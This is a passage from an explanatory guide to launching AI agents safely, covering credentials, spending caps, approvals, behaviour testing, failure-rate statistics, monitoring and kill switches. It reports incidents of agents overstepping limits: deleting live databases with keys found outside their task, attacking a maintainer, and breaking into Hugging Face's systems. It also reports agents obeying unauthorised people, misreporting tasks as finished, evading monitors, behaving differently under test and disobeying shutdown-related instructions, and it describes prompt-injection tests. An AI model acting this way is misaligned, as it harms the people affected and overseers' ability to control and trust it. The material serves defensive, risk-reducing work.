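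Operators can go further and keep the credential away from the agent altogether. The agent sends its request to a proxy, a separate program that adds the credential and forwards the request. Thakker says this is the only way to keep a key out of the agent when a service accepts only permanent keys. The proxy needs a list of permitted destinations and actions, because otherwise it will add credentials to harmful requests too. Thakker's advice comes from practice and he reports no measurements, but it agrees closely with advice from NIST and the NCSC.

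The evidence for this item is a list of every credential with its owner and expiry time, and a test of whether the credentials expire. The tester copies a one-hour credential, tries it from another computer, then tries it again on the original machine the next day. The services should refuse both attempts. A common failure is storing a short-lived credential beside a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that can obtain new ones. Thakker points out that this recreates the permanent secret the operator meant to avoid.

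Credential expiry does not stop an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have. Even a credential that expires after one minute would give the example agent time for 40 actions.

### Spending and speed

A limit on each payment is useful only alongside a limit on the total. With a limit of $20 per payment and no other cap, the example agent could spend $800 a minute if every action were a purchase. A weekly cap of $200 would stop it after ten $20 payments. The bank or card issuer should enforce the cap, because the harness itself may be faulty.

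The model's supplier also charges for use, usually by the amount of text processed, so an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill without using the payment card. The operator needs a separate cap with the supplier and should find out whether reaching it stops the agent or only triggers a warning email.

Rate limits reduce the damage an agent can do before anyone notices a fault. At 40 actions a minute, the example agent could send 2,400 messages in an hour. If the mail service accepted only ten an hour, a supervisor returning from a one-hour meeting would have at most ten messages to correct. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend rate limits partly because they interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious ones.

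After watching the bank decline a single payment above the limit, the tester checks the cap on total spending by making a series of small payments that together exceed it. The tester does the same with messages. A common mistake is to cap each agent separately. If the main agent and its three sub-agents could each send ten messages an hour, the real limit would be 40 an hour. A weekly spending cap can also miss a subscription, because its first payment is small and the later ones fall in other weeks.

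### Approval and backups

Some actions need a person's approval because they can't be undone. The six agencies insist that the designer or operator decide which actions these are, because an agent that makes this decision could exempt itself from approval. At the rate estimated earlier, the example agent would take at least 80 irreversible actions a week, or 16 per working day. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need about half an hour a day, which one person can manage.

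Requiring approval for every action would make reviewers less careful, as Anthropic's test showed. The example agent could answer questions in public fault reports without approval, since the people there expect replies. It would need a person's approval to email someone new, post publicly outside a fault report or buy from a new seller.

Approval works best when preparing an action and carrying it out require different permissions. For example, the agent can write and queue an email, but only a person's account can send it. A Biometric Update contributor adds that high-risk approvals should require something the agent cannot produce, such as a fingerprint, and that each approval should cover only the exact request the person saw.

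To check that the agent needs approval to email a new address, the tester asks it to send such an email and confirms in the mail service's log that no email was sent before a person approved it. The tester then edits the approved text, which should cancel the approval. The item fails if the agent can send the email without approval some other way, for example by opening the mailbox's website in a browser and pressing "send" there.

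Backups let an operator undo some of the mistakes that limits and approvals don't prevent. The agent must not be able to change or delete the backups, so they need a separate account whose credentials the agent cannot obtain. For the example agent, a backup would include its memory, settings, message queue and logs. If the operator makes one every night, a failure could erase up to a day's records, covering about 143 tasks.

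The tester should try to delete the backup with the agent's credentials and confirm that the attempt fails, then restore the backup on a different machine and open the files. A report that last night's backup succeeded is not enough evidence that the data can be recovered, because backups fail when they share an account with the original data or when nobody has tried to restore them. Backups can't recall a sent email or reverse a payment, so they do not replace approval for such actions.

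### Dealing with strangers

People who meet the agent need to know that it is an AI system and how to contact its operator. Staufer and colleagues found that most developers describe no default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI. The NCSC asks organisations to make the source of an agent's activity as easy as possible for others to recognise, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. Two methods Turner mentions are adding identifying information to outgoing messages and using internet addresses that anyone can look up and trace to the organisation.

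The example agent should be labeled on its profile, in each email and in each fix, because a maintainer who reads an email may never see the profile. A tester can show one of the fixes to someone unfamiliar with the project. That person should be able to tell that an AI system made it and get a reply from a human within a day. The agent fails this item if the label names only the model's developer, who can't correct the agent, or if the agent answers the contact mailbox itself.

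The agent must also follow the rules of the sites it uses. Open-source projects differ in whether they accept code written by AI, and some require a person who understands the change to submit it. The operator should read the rules of each of the 12 projects, record the date, and program the harness to block access to all other projects. This matches the NCSC's advice to deny network access by default and permit only the connections the work requires.

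As evidence, the tester compares the list of permitted sites with the recorded rules, then asks the agent to submit a fix to a thirteenth project. The harness should refuse the submission. Rules change, so the item will fail later if nobody rereads them. A maintainer may also ask the agent to stay away, so the operator needs a quick way to add the maintainer's project to the blocked list and shouldn't rely on the model's memory of the request.

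Finally, one named person must be in charge of the agent. The NCSC accepts a named group for higher-risk agents, but each member may then assume that another will answer a maintainer's complaint. The person needs the authority and access to halt the agent without asking anyone, and a deputy for nights and holidays. A tester can check this by phoning outside office hours and asking the person to withdraw one of the agent's credentials. The item fails if the named person has left the organisation or needs the builder's password. Until the operator has arranged this cover, the agent can run only during office hours, which the NCSC suggests as a starting point.

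### Three incidents

#### MJ Rathbun, February 2026

An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent's account then published an attack on him that ran to about 1,100 words. Shambaugh's post about the incident on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, includes a statement from the agent's anonymous operator.

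The operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could find and fix faults in scientific software. They told it to schedule its own work and blog about it. When it reported that someone had commented on its code, they usually told it to respond without checking with them first. They said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it was published. After the agent reported the criticism, they told it to "act more professional". The agent's account published an apology, but the attack stayed online and the operator kept the agent running for six more days.

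The agent's instruction file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not back down. The file also had rules against behaving offensively or leaking private information, with everything else listed as "fair game". These limits on how the agent treated other people were only instructions, in a file it was allowed to edit. The operator does not know when some of the more combative lines appeared.

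Some of the nine items were in place, including separate accounts for the agent and a sandbox, but these protected the operator's data and did not protect Shambaugh. Requiring the operator's approval before the agent published anything about a named person would probably have prevented the attack, provided the blogging tool enforced the requirement and the operator read the post. A contact address and a named person responsible for the agent might have got the post taken down sooner. Matplotlib also required a human who understood each change, so an operator who followed its rules would not have let the agent submit code alone.

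This assumes the agent acted by itself. Shambaugh gives that a probability of 75%, with 20% for an attack the operator directed or approved and 5% for a human pretending to be an AI. An operator who wanted the attack would also have approved it.

#### A database deleted in nine seconds, April 2026

Jer Crane, who runs the car-rental software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. By his account, the agent was doing routine work in a test version of the system when a credential failed. It searched other files, found a key created for managing web addresses, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

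The key's permissions extended far beyond web addresses. Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the agent deleted them too. Railway later recovered the data. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them, but they did not limit what the key could do.

A key with narrower permissions would probably have prevented the deletion. Backups in a separate account would have limited the damage, even if nobody had noticed the key. A rule in the harness against deleting data might not have helped, because the agent could contact Railway directly with the key it had found. Railway had to enforce the limit itself, either by refusing the request or by delaying the deletion.

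#### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and told the agent to make no changes without his permission. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies.

Lemkin reported that the agent told him a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate customers' development databases from their live ones.

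That separation would probably have prevented the loss. An agent developing an application needs a copy of the database and doesn't need a credential that can delete the original. Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction. The agent was also wrong about the rollback, which is a good reason to have a person test the restore before launch instead of asking the agent whether it would work.

#### The advantage of hindsight

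Checklist items are easy to match to an incident once the outcome is known. Before the deletion at PocketOS, the dangerous key was one line in a file unrelated to the agent's task, and a reviewer could have approved it because its purpose was innocent. Finding the danger would have required listing every key the agent could reach and testing what each could do.

Published incidents are also a biased sample. People publish accounts of deleted databases, but seldom of agents that had the same excessive permissions and never used them, or of limits that prevented a loss. Three incidents can show how a failure happens, but not how often a missing limit leads to one or how much a checklist would reduce the risk.

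In two of the three cases, a launch checklist might never have been used, because Crane and Lemkin were using coding agents to build software and had no reason to regard this as a public launch. The checklist would have helped only if they had applied it whenever an agent could reach live data. A fairer test of the nine items would be to describe each setup to reviewers who don't know what happened, mix in setups that caused no trouble, and count how many of each kind they would have stopped.

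## Testing the agent's behaviour before launch

Testers give the agent work in a safe copy of its environment and watch what it does with the access it has. This can reveal problems that limits on permissions and spending can't prevent, such as the example agent sending a rude or false reply to someone who wrote to it first. A pass is stronger evidence when the tests closely resemble the real work, there are many runs, and the testers chose the pass mark before they saw the results.

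### Why the model's own results are not enough

The company that supplies a model hasn't tested it with this operator's instructions, tools and memory, which can greatly affect its behaviour. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) tested three models in two set-ups, one with weak instructions and loosely defined tools, and the other with fuller instructions, reference material and safeguards. All the exchanges were designed to make the models fail. The middle model failed 49.8% of them in the poor set-up and 0.5% in the better one, while the strongest model failed 49.0% and 0.8%.

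The author's own company made the tool that produced these figures, AI models did the scoring, and the better set-up may have suited the tool's tests, so the exact percentages deserve caution. But on these tests, an operator who paid for the strongest model and gave it vague instructions would have done much worse than one who set up the middle model carefully.

Some faults appear only when the parts work together. If the harness reports an error in a form that the model misreads as success, the example agent will tell a maintainer about a fix it never submitted. Tests of the model alone would miss this. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant connected to a company's email and files. Until Microsoft repaired the fault, a specially written email could expose private data without the user clicking on anything,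 because the model read strangers' messages and was also connected to private files.

Testers also need to look at more than the agent's final answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends examining the trajectory, the full record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, because many failures are visible nowhere else. The example agent might submit a good fix after searching through unrelated private files.

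### From ordinary tasks to hard ones

Testing should start with ordinary tasks, because a basic fault would undermine the later tests. If the agent can't submit a simple fix, for example, testers can't learn how it behaves when a maintainer rejects one.

#### Ordinary tasks

The agent works in a copy of its real environment, with copies of the 12 projects, a mailbox that delivers only to the testers and a payment service that records purchases without making them. Huo and colleagues advise running complete tasks there and checking every effect, including the files the agent wrote and the outside services it called. Old fault reports make good test tasks because they describe real problems and the testers know how people solved them.

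OpenAI has tried something similar with its chat models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour to predict how common it would be after release. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour later changed substantially, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual difficult prompts. Both figures cover only the kinds of misbehaviour for which OpenAI had such prompts.

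The test environment has to match the real one closely. In the worst forecast by Williams and colleagues, the predicted rate of one type of misbehaviour was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test environment and the real one. Agent tests often have the same weakness. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) criticises several well-known safety tests for using artificial tools that always return the same prepared output. The paper promotes its own, more realistic platform, but the criticism is easy to check. For example, a simulated mail service that accepts every message can't be used to test what the agent does when an email bounces.

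#### Awkward cases

Next, the testers check how the agent responds to difficult people. One plays a maintainer who rejects a good fix without giving a reason, and another insults the agent. Two more ask for opposite changes to the same file. For each case, the testers write down acceptable responses in advance. After a rejection, the agent may ask one polite question or move on to other work, but it may not submit the same fix again or write about the maintainer elsewhere. If testers had run this test on MJ Rathbun, they might have foreseen its attack on Scott Shambaugh.

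Testers should also simulate faults in the agent's tools. For example, they could make the mail service send a message but report an error, then check whether the agent keeps resending it. Developers seldom run such tests. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered qualities such as security, speed or recovery from faults, and most of those were about security.

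#### Planted instructions

To test for prompt injection, the testers put instructions where the agent will read them, such as in a fault report or a project file. Each instruction is to do something harmless that the agent's written purpose forbids, such as emailing an address the testers control. The testers then check the mail service's log to see what happened. If the agent tried to send the email and the harness blocked it, the testers should record both the attempt and the block, because the agent followed a stranger's instruction and might do so again where no limit exists.

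#### Long runs

An agent that obeys a rule in its first hour may break it later because, as the NCSC warned, the harness may compress earlier text and lose the rule. Work on a single software fault often takes more than 40 steps, according to Huo and colleagues, and the example agent handles about 143 tasks a day. Testers can tell the agent at the start to leave one project alone, then give it an easy fault to fix in that project after one hour and again after 20 hours. If it refuses the first time but takes on the fault the second time, the operator should move the rule into the harness.

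#### Several agents together

Finally, the testers run the main agent with its three sub-agents. They check whether a planted instruction reaches the main agent through a sub-agent's summary, and whether the main agent detects a plainly wrong test result reported by a sub-agent. Huo and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,600 records from multi-agent systems, which identified 14 kinds of failure and found that poor coordination was as harmful as mistakes by a single model. The agent will also encounter other people's agents, and two agents that answer each other's comments automatically could fill a public discussion with hundreds of messages while no operator is watching.

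### Two weeks with live agents

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks testing six working agents, and many tried to make the agents fail. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a model to messaging services, memory, tools and scheduled jobs. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer, separate from the researchers' own), with email and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines and edit their own instructions.

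The paper presents eleven cases of failure and counts at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information and damaged the systems they ran on. Some started background processes with no end point, or used computing resources without limit. One agent gave out a Social Security number that it had earlier refused to disclose. Another said more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but kept responding. Unsafe behaviour also spread when one agent, without being asked, gave another a document that an outsider had planted.

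Several agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One disabled its own email program to protect a secret and reported that it had deleted the secret, which was still recoverable. A tester relying on the agent's report would have recorded a pass. Evidence that a task was completed has to come from the mail service, the files or the bank.

The agents also resisted some attempts. In one, two agents recognised a fraudulent email, but they confirmed this through the account that the sender claimed to have taken over. That method could fail the next time, which is another reason to read the trajectory even when the agents pass.

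Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure. One example is enough to prove that a failure is possible, but their study cannot show how often agents fail. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly, and they gave the agents far more access than a launch checklist's permissions check would allow. An agent with tighter limits might have done much less damage. People prompted most of the agents' actions, so the study provides little evidence about long periods of unsupervised work.

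It can be worth letting people explore the agent freely as well as running a fixed list of tests. In one exercise, twenty curious people found problems that a list written in advance would probably have missed. The builder can turn each discovery into a test and repeat it before every later launch.

### Choosing the pass mark first

People who set a pass mark after seeing the results are tempted to set it low enough for the agent to pass. If the agent fails three runs out of 100, the builder may decide that one test was unfair, one failure was trivial and one came from a slow network. Each excuse may be true, but the builder is unlikely to look as hard for reasons to disqualify the 97 passes.

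Before testing starts, the tester, ideally someone other than the builder, should therefore write down the pass mark, the number of runs and who will judge unclear cases. For the example agent, the rule might allow five faulty fixes in 100, because maintainers review every fix, but no attempts to contact a person who did not write first. If the agent fails and the builder repairs the fault, the count starts again with new test cases, because the repair may work only for the case that exposed the fault.

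Repeating a test until the agent passes makes the result almost meaningless. An agent that fails 3% of its tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 100 in a row. If the builder can run up to five batches of 100 tasks and discard any with failures, the chance of getting a clean batch rises to 22%.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for deciding whether a changed coding agent is better than the original. The researchers fixed the rule, the tasks and the analysis program before each comparison, ran the comparison once and did not look at the outcomes until it had ended. The first two candidates had done best in earlier screening, but on new tasks each succeeded slightly less often than the original. One succeeded in 62 of 288 runs, compared with 63 for the original, and the other in 101 of 512, compared with 103. A candidate that leads an early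 round has often done so partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to new tasks.

Fixing the measure in advance also makes disappointing results harder to hide. Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that their method would beat the simple assumption that each misbehaviour stays as common as in the previous model. Their method did better in 11 of 20 categories, which they could have reported as a success. But the measure they had registered was an average over all categories, and on that measure they found no support for the prediction.

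### What a clean record proves

An agent may pass every test run and still have a rare fault that the runs missed. Testers therefore need to work out how high its failure rate could be before a record with no failures would be surprising.

If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. A larger p makes a clean record less likely. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

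(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 runs, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, uses the same formula for 20 and 50 trials. The last column below applies each bound to the example agent's 1,000 tasks a week.

| Runs, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Bad tasks a week at that rate |
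|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30 |
| 299 | just under 1% | 10 |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 1 |

If an agent completes 100 test runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 30 bad tasks a week if it handles 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. The 3% limit means only that an agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 100 runs.

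The example agent would need about two days at its normal pace to complete 299 runs. Checking them takes longer, about 50 hours if a person spends ten minutes on each run. An operator can reasonably reserve this effort for behaviour that would do serious harm and accept a weaker bound for harmless mistakes.

One failure in 100 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7%, from 3.0% with no failures. A tester who wants to allow for one failure and still show a rate below 1% needs 473 runs, and has to choose that number before starting.

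### Why the true rate may be higher

The formula assumes independent runs, but test runs are often too similar to be independent. Suppose the testers write ten scenarios and run each one ten times. If the scenario almost entirely determines whether the agent fails, the repeats add little, and the 100 runs provide about as much evidence as ten. The upper bound is then 26% instead of 3%. Repeats are still useful for finding faults that appear only occasionally, but testers learn more about the variety of real work from new scenarios. *Physical AI* warns that trials can also be related because they share equipment or people, or run one after another. Runs are also related if the agent's memory carries over from one test to the next.

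The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. If all the tasks came from three of the 12 projects, it does not cover the other nine. The operator needs to repeat the tests after changing the model or a tool, and strangers can change the conditions at any time by sending the agent something new. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops more elaborate statistical guarantees for agents, but cautions that they depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and that the results can change substantially if the assumptions do.

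Williams and colleagues point out that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. A pass then shows only how the agent behaves during tests, although a failure is still evidence of a problem. More clean runs do not make a pass better evidence about real use, because the same difference may affect all of them. Realistic tasks reduce the problem, which is another reason to use old fault reports instead of invented ones.

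Testers may also not have encountered some kinds of failure yet. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, propose a way to decide when to stop testing. After each test, their method calculates an upper bound on the chance that the next one will reveal a previously unseen kind of failure. Testers can check the bound as often as they like and stop once it is low enough, without weakening the statistical guarantee. The clean-record formula doesn't allow testers to stop this way because it requires a fixed number of runs.

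Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 records of people using coding agents. An AI model had identified the failures in these records, and software had sorted them into 538 kinds. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, partly because the true chance started at only about 15% and fell slowly. The example agent would take three weeks to handle that many tasks. If the chance were exactly 10%, the agent would still have a 65% chance of producing a new kind of failure in its first ten tasks after launch.

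Automated grading can reduce the work of checking. When Li and colleagues used an imperfect automatic grader and checked only a sample of its decisions, the number of sessions that needed a reliable verdict fell to 896. The total number of sessions rose to 8,943 because the method has to allow for the grader's mistakes. This is worthwhile when the agent costs little to run and people's time is expensive.

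Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats a spelling mistake and a deleted database alike. No practical number of tests can rule out a very rare and very harmful failure, so operators have to rely on limits that prevent harmful actions or on backups that undo them.

### Readiness checklists and scores

Several researchers have tried to combine such evidence to decide whether an agent is ready. Huo and colleagues offer a checklist for organisations to confirm before launch that they record the agent's trajectories, know the likely failures in their field, have set acceptance criteria, have tested the whole agent in a realistic copy of its working environment, and can undo mistakes. The advice is sensible, but the paper includes no experiment testing whether organisations that use the checklist have fewer failures. Its title refers to risk-free deployment, although Huo and colleagues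 acknowledge that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing is enough. Two of the three authors work at universities and the third at IBM, which sells agent software.

Qi and colleagues suggest different measures for different uses. These include how often an agent breaks a rule during a task, as well as whether it completes the task. This helps testers decide what to measure, but each operator still has to choose the pass mark.

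Bousetouane proposes a single number, the ProofAgent Index, which combines four scores from 0 to 100 for the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's control over it. Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, which makes the tool that calculates the index, and so has an interest in showing that the index works.

The evidence for the index is thin. Bousetouane calculated it for 12 configurations and then gave each an exam of ten exchanges, which eight failed and four passed. The failing configuration had the lower index in 98% of the pairs of one failure and one pass, counting a tie as half, but there were only 32 such pairs. Even a perfect result on ten independent exchanges would leave an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. The exam and its marking also came from the same tool as the index, so both would miss any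 kind of failure that the tool cannot detect.

The published figures also raise doubts about whether the index adds anything to ordinary behaviour tests. Bousetouane reports that the behaviour score alone ranked only 80% of the pairs correctly. But in the paper's results table, all four configurations that passed scored at least 96 for behaviour, and none that failed scored above 53. On those figures, the behaviour score separated the two groups perfectly and did slightly better than the index.

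Combining scores can hide a serious problem. An agent that scored 95 on three parts and 40 on the organisation's control over it would have an index of about 77, enough for the rating "ready with caveats". The low score might mean that nobody knows how to withdraw the agent's credentials. Bousetouane therefore adds "hard blocks", which prevent approval after a critical failure whatever the other scores are. Missing evidence also prevents approval. An operator can adopt both rules without the index by withholding approval if the agent fails any of the most serious tests, and by treating a test that nobody has run as failed.

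## Noticing trouble and stopping the agent: what a kill switch must do

Tests and limits will miss some failures, so the operator also needs a way to stop the agent while it is doing harm. A kill switch can do this only after someone has noticed the problem and decided to use it. Stopping time, measured from the agent's first harmful action to its last action of any kind, therefore includes the time to notice, the time to decide, and the time the switch takes to work, which is often the shortest of the three.

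### What a delay costs

A simple formula estimates the damage:

harmful actions ≈ rate × (detection time + decision time + halting time) + residual actions

A residual action is one that still takes effect after the agent is stopped, such as a queued message that an outside mail service sends on schedule.

Suppose the example agent develops a fault while working at its full speed of 40 actions a minute. A monitor takes 5 minutes to detect the fault, the operator takes 30 minutes to decide what to do, and the controls take 1 minute to work. Nobody cancels the 60 queued messages.

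40 × (5 + 30 + 1) + 60 = 1,500 actions

The decision accounts for 1,200 of these. If the harness instead pauses the agent automatically at the alert, people can take their 30 minutes while nothing happens:

40 × (5 + 1) + 60 = 300 actions

A faster off-switch would achieve much less. Even if the controls worked instantly, the first total would fall only to 1,460.

The formula is crude. It counts every action after the fault as harmful, although many would only read a file. It also assumes a steady rate, so it undercounts harmful actions if the agent keeps starting sub-agents. Most importantly, it treats all actions as equally harmful. The agent at PocketOS deleted the live database in nine seconds, too quickly for a monitor and operator to stop it. Only limits set in advance protect against a single disastrous action like this.

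Those limits also change which delay matters most. If the mail service accepts only ten new messages an hour, the agent can send about six during the 36 minutes, so the 60 messages already in the queue become the larger problem.

### Noticing the problem

The simplest monitors count what an agent does. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular suggests sending an agent's requests through a gateway that watches for sudden bursts of activity, unusually large data transfers and repeated permission denials. For the example agent, three declined payments in a row could trigger an alert. Such rules are fast and take little computing power, but they would miss an unfair accusation against a maintainer.

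A second AI model can read the messages and judge their content. OpenAI uses models to examine its agents' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This kind of monitor can miss many attacks. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time.

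Anthropic designed those attacks for the test, so its monitoring may do better with ordinary faults. But the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten attempts, so running it again would not have found them. An operator gains more by adding a different kind of monitor, such as a simple count of messages to new addresses.

The people the agent affects may notice trouble first. A maintainer who receives a strange email from the agent knows about it at once, but an operator who reads the contact mailbox once a day can take 24 hours to find out. Complaints about the agent should therefore reach the person on duty the same way automatic alerts do.

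Monitors also break, and a broken monitor raises no alerts. The harness can guard against this by pausing the agent whenever a minute passes without a signal from the monitor.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the following dates:

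| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test does not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage and another alert, OpenAI takes the affected internal service offline and cancels the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents gain access to the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
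| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection to Hugging Face and stops the test |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work using the main model's family |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version of the model, which it had missed |

OpenAI did not detect the break-in while it was happening. The alert that led to the agents' discovery came eleven days after they first accessed the internet. By then, Hugging Face had detected and disrupted the intrusion itself, as the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House subcommittee noted in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). They were concerned that OpenAI "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time".

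Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a different weakness. The monitoring system raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to a particular test but let it continue. Their decision may have seemed reasonable, because the test measured how well models could attack computer systems and some suspicious activity was normal. After the second alert, OpenAI shut down the affected service but resumed testing two days later. The leaders in charge of the response did not yet understand the significance of the messages the agents were exchanging.

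Halting took time as well. Nine days after OpenAI stopped the test, it was still finding and shutting down versions of the model.

These agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, so the company might catch a public agent sooner. But most operators have far fewer security staff than OpenAI.

### Deciding to stop

OpenAI has since changed what its staff do after an alert. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, now page people at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They may also end the activity sooner.

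The rule helps because it settles in advance what happens when people are unsure. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert leads to a pause unless someone can show the alert is false. But an alert about suspicious activity inside the test network might not have counted as severe, and then the rule would have changed nothing.

OpenAI has a separate goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find something concerning, so the total delay could reach an hour. In that time, an agent as fast as the one in the example could take 2,400 actions before the pause.

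OpenAI estimates with the benefit of hindsight that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Someone would still have had to respond to the page, so OpenAI is working on ending tests automatically when nobody answers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026), OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, but for now people decide whether to shut down.

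The operator of a small agent can already have it pause automatically after an alert, because a mistaken pause delays little work. If each of the example agent's 1,000 weekly tasks took ten actions and the monitor wrongly flagged one action in 1,000, the operator would get ten false alerts a week. If each took 30 minutes to clear, the agent would lose five of the week's 168 hours and finish about 30 tasks late. Each time an alert was real, the pause would prevent up to 1,200 actions.

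Frequent false alerts may also lead people to dismiss alerts without reading them, much as the reviewers in Anthropic's test approved dangerous commands late in a session. The operator should correct any rule that keeps raising false alerts, and require a written reason each time someone resumes the agent.

### What the controls have to stop

Most agents in the AI Agent Index have a documented way to pause or stop them, but far fewer organisations have tested one. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. The company sells security products, and some of the 79% may have a switch they have never tested.

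Closing the program in which the agent runs is not enough. For the example agent, the operator has to deal with seven things:

| What to stop | How the operator stops it | What can happen if the operator forgets it |
|---|---|---|
| The running process | End the harness program on its server | The agent carries on |
| Sub-agents | End each one, using a list kept outside the agent | One of them continues its part of the task |
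| Scheduled jobs and automatic restarts | Turn them off before ending the process | A new email or a routine restart brings the agent back |
| Credentials | Cancel keys, passwords and open sessions at each service | A surviving process can still use the mailbox or card |
| Network access | Block all connections from the agent's machines | A surviving process can still contact outside services |
| The link to the model | Cancel the key for the model supplier | A surviving process can still obtain new decisions |
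| Queued messages | Cancel them at the mail service | Strangers receive up to 60 more messages |

The order of the shutdown steps matters. Blocking the network is a good first step because it quickly cuts off everything on the agent's own machines, but it doesn't affect the mail queue, which the mail service holds elsewhere. The operator then has to turn off automatic restarts before stopping the agent. Many servers run a program that restarts software after a crash, and it may treat a deliberate stop as a crash and start the agent again within seconds.

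Cancelling the agent's credentials usually takes the most work, since each service has its own procedure. Changing a password may leave existing sessions open, and the operator has to end those separately. The operator also needs a separate administrator's login for the mail service, because if the agent's login is the only one, cancelling it locks the operator out of the queue.

Cancelling the model supplier's key prevents new decisions, but the harness may still carry out requests the model has already made. Some harnesses switch to another supplier when the first one stops responding, so the operator has to cancel the second supplier's key too.

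The layers overlap so that one can make up for a mistake in another. If the operator overlooks a sub-agent, it can do little without credentials, a network connection or a model. Some companies now sell tools that combine several layers. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and block the credentials involved. MuleSoft claims that the halt works even if an agent tries to evade it. An operator should test that claim before relying on it.

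To confirm that the stop worked, the operator should check the records of the mail service, the bank and the site that hosts the projects rather than rely on the agent's own report.

### Why the switch must be outside the agent

Typing "stop" into a chat with the agent sends the model more text. The harness may not pass that text on until the current tool has finished, which could take an hour if the tool is running a long set of tests. The model may misread the instruction or lose it when the harness compresses earlier text, and a sub-agent may never receive it. These failures can happen without the model resisting, but *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) also describes experiments in which models disobeyed instructions when obeying would have shut down another model.

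A control outside the agent works whether or not the model follows instructions to stop. It should run on a different machine, under an account the agent cannot use, and the agent should have no permission to change it. The person on duty must also be able to reach it when the agent's server is overloaded or unresponsive. A stop button on a web page hosted by that server could fail in either case.

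The monitor also needs to be separate from the agent. If the agent can edit the logs that the monitor reads, or turn off the alerts, an automatic pause may never start.

### Pausing, stopping and undoing

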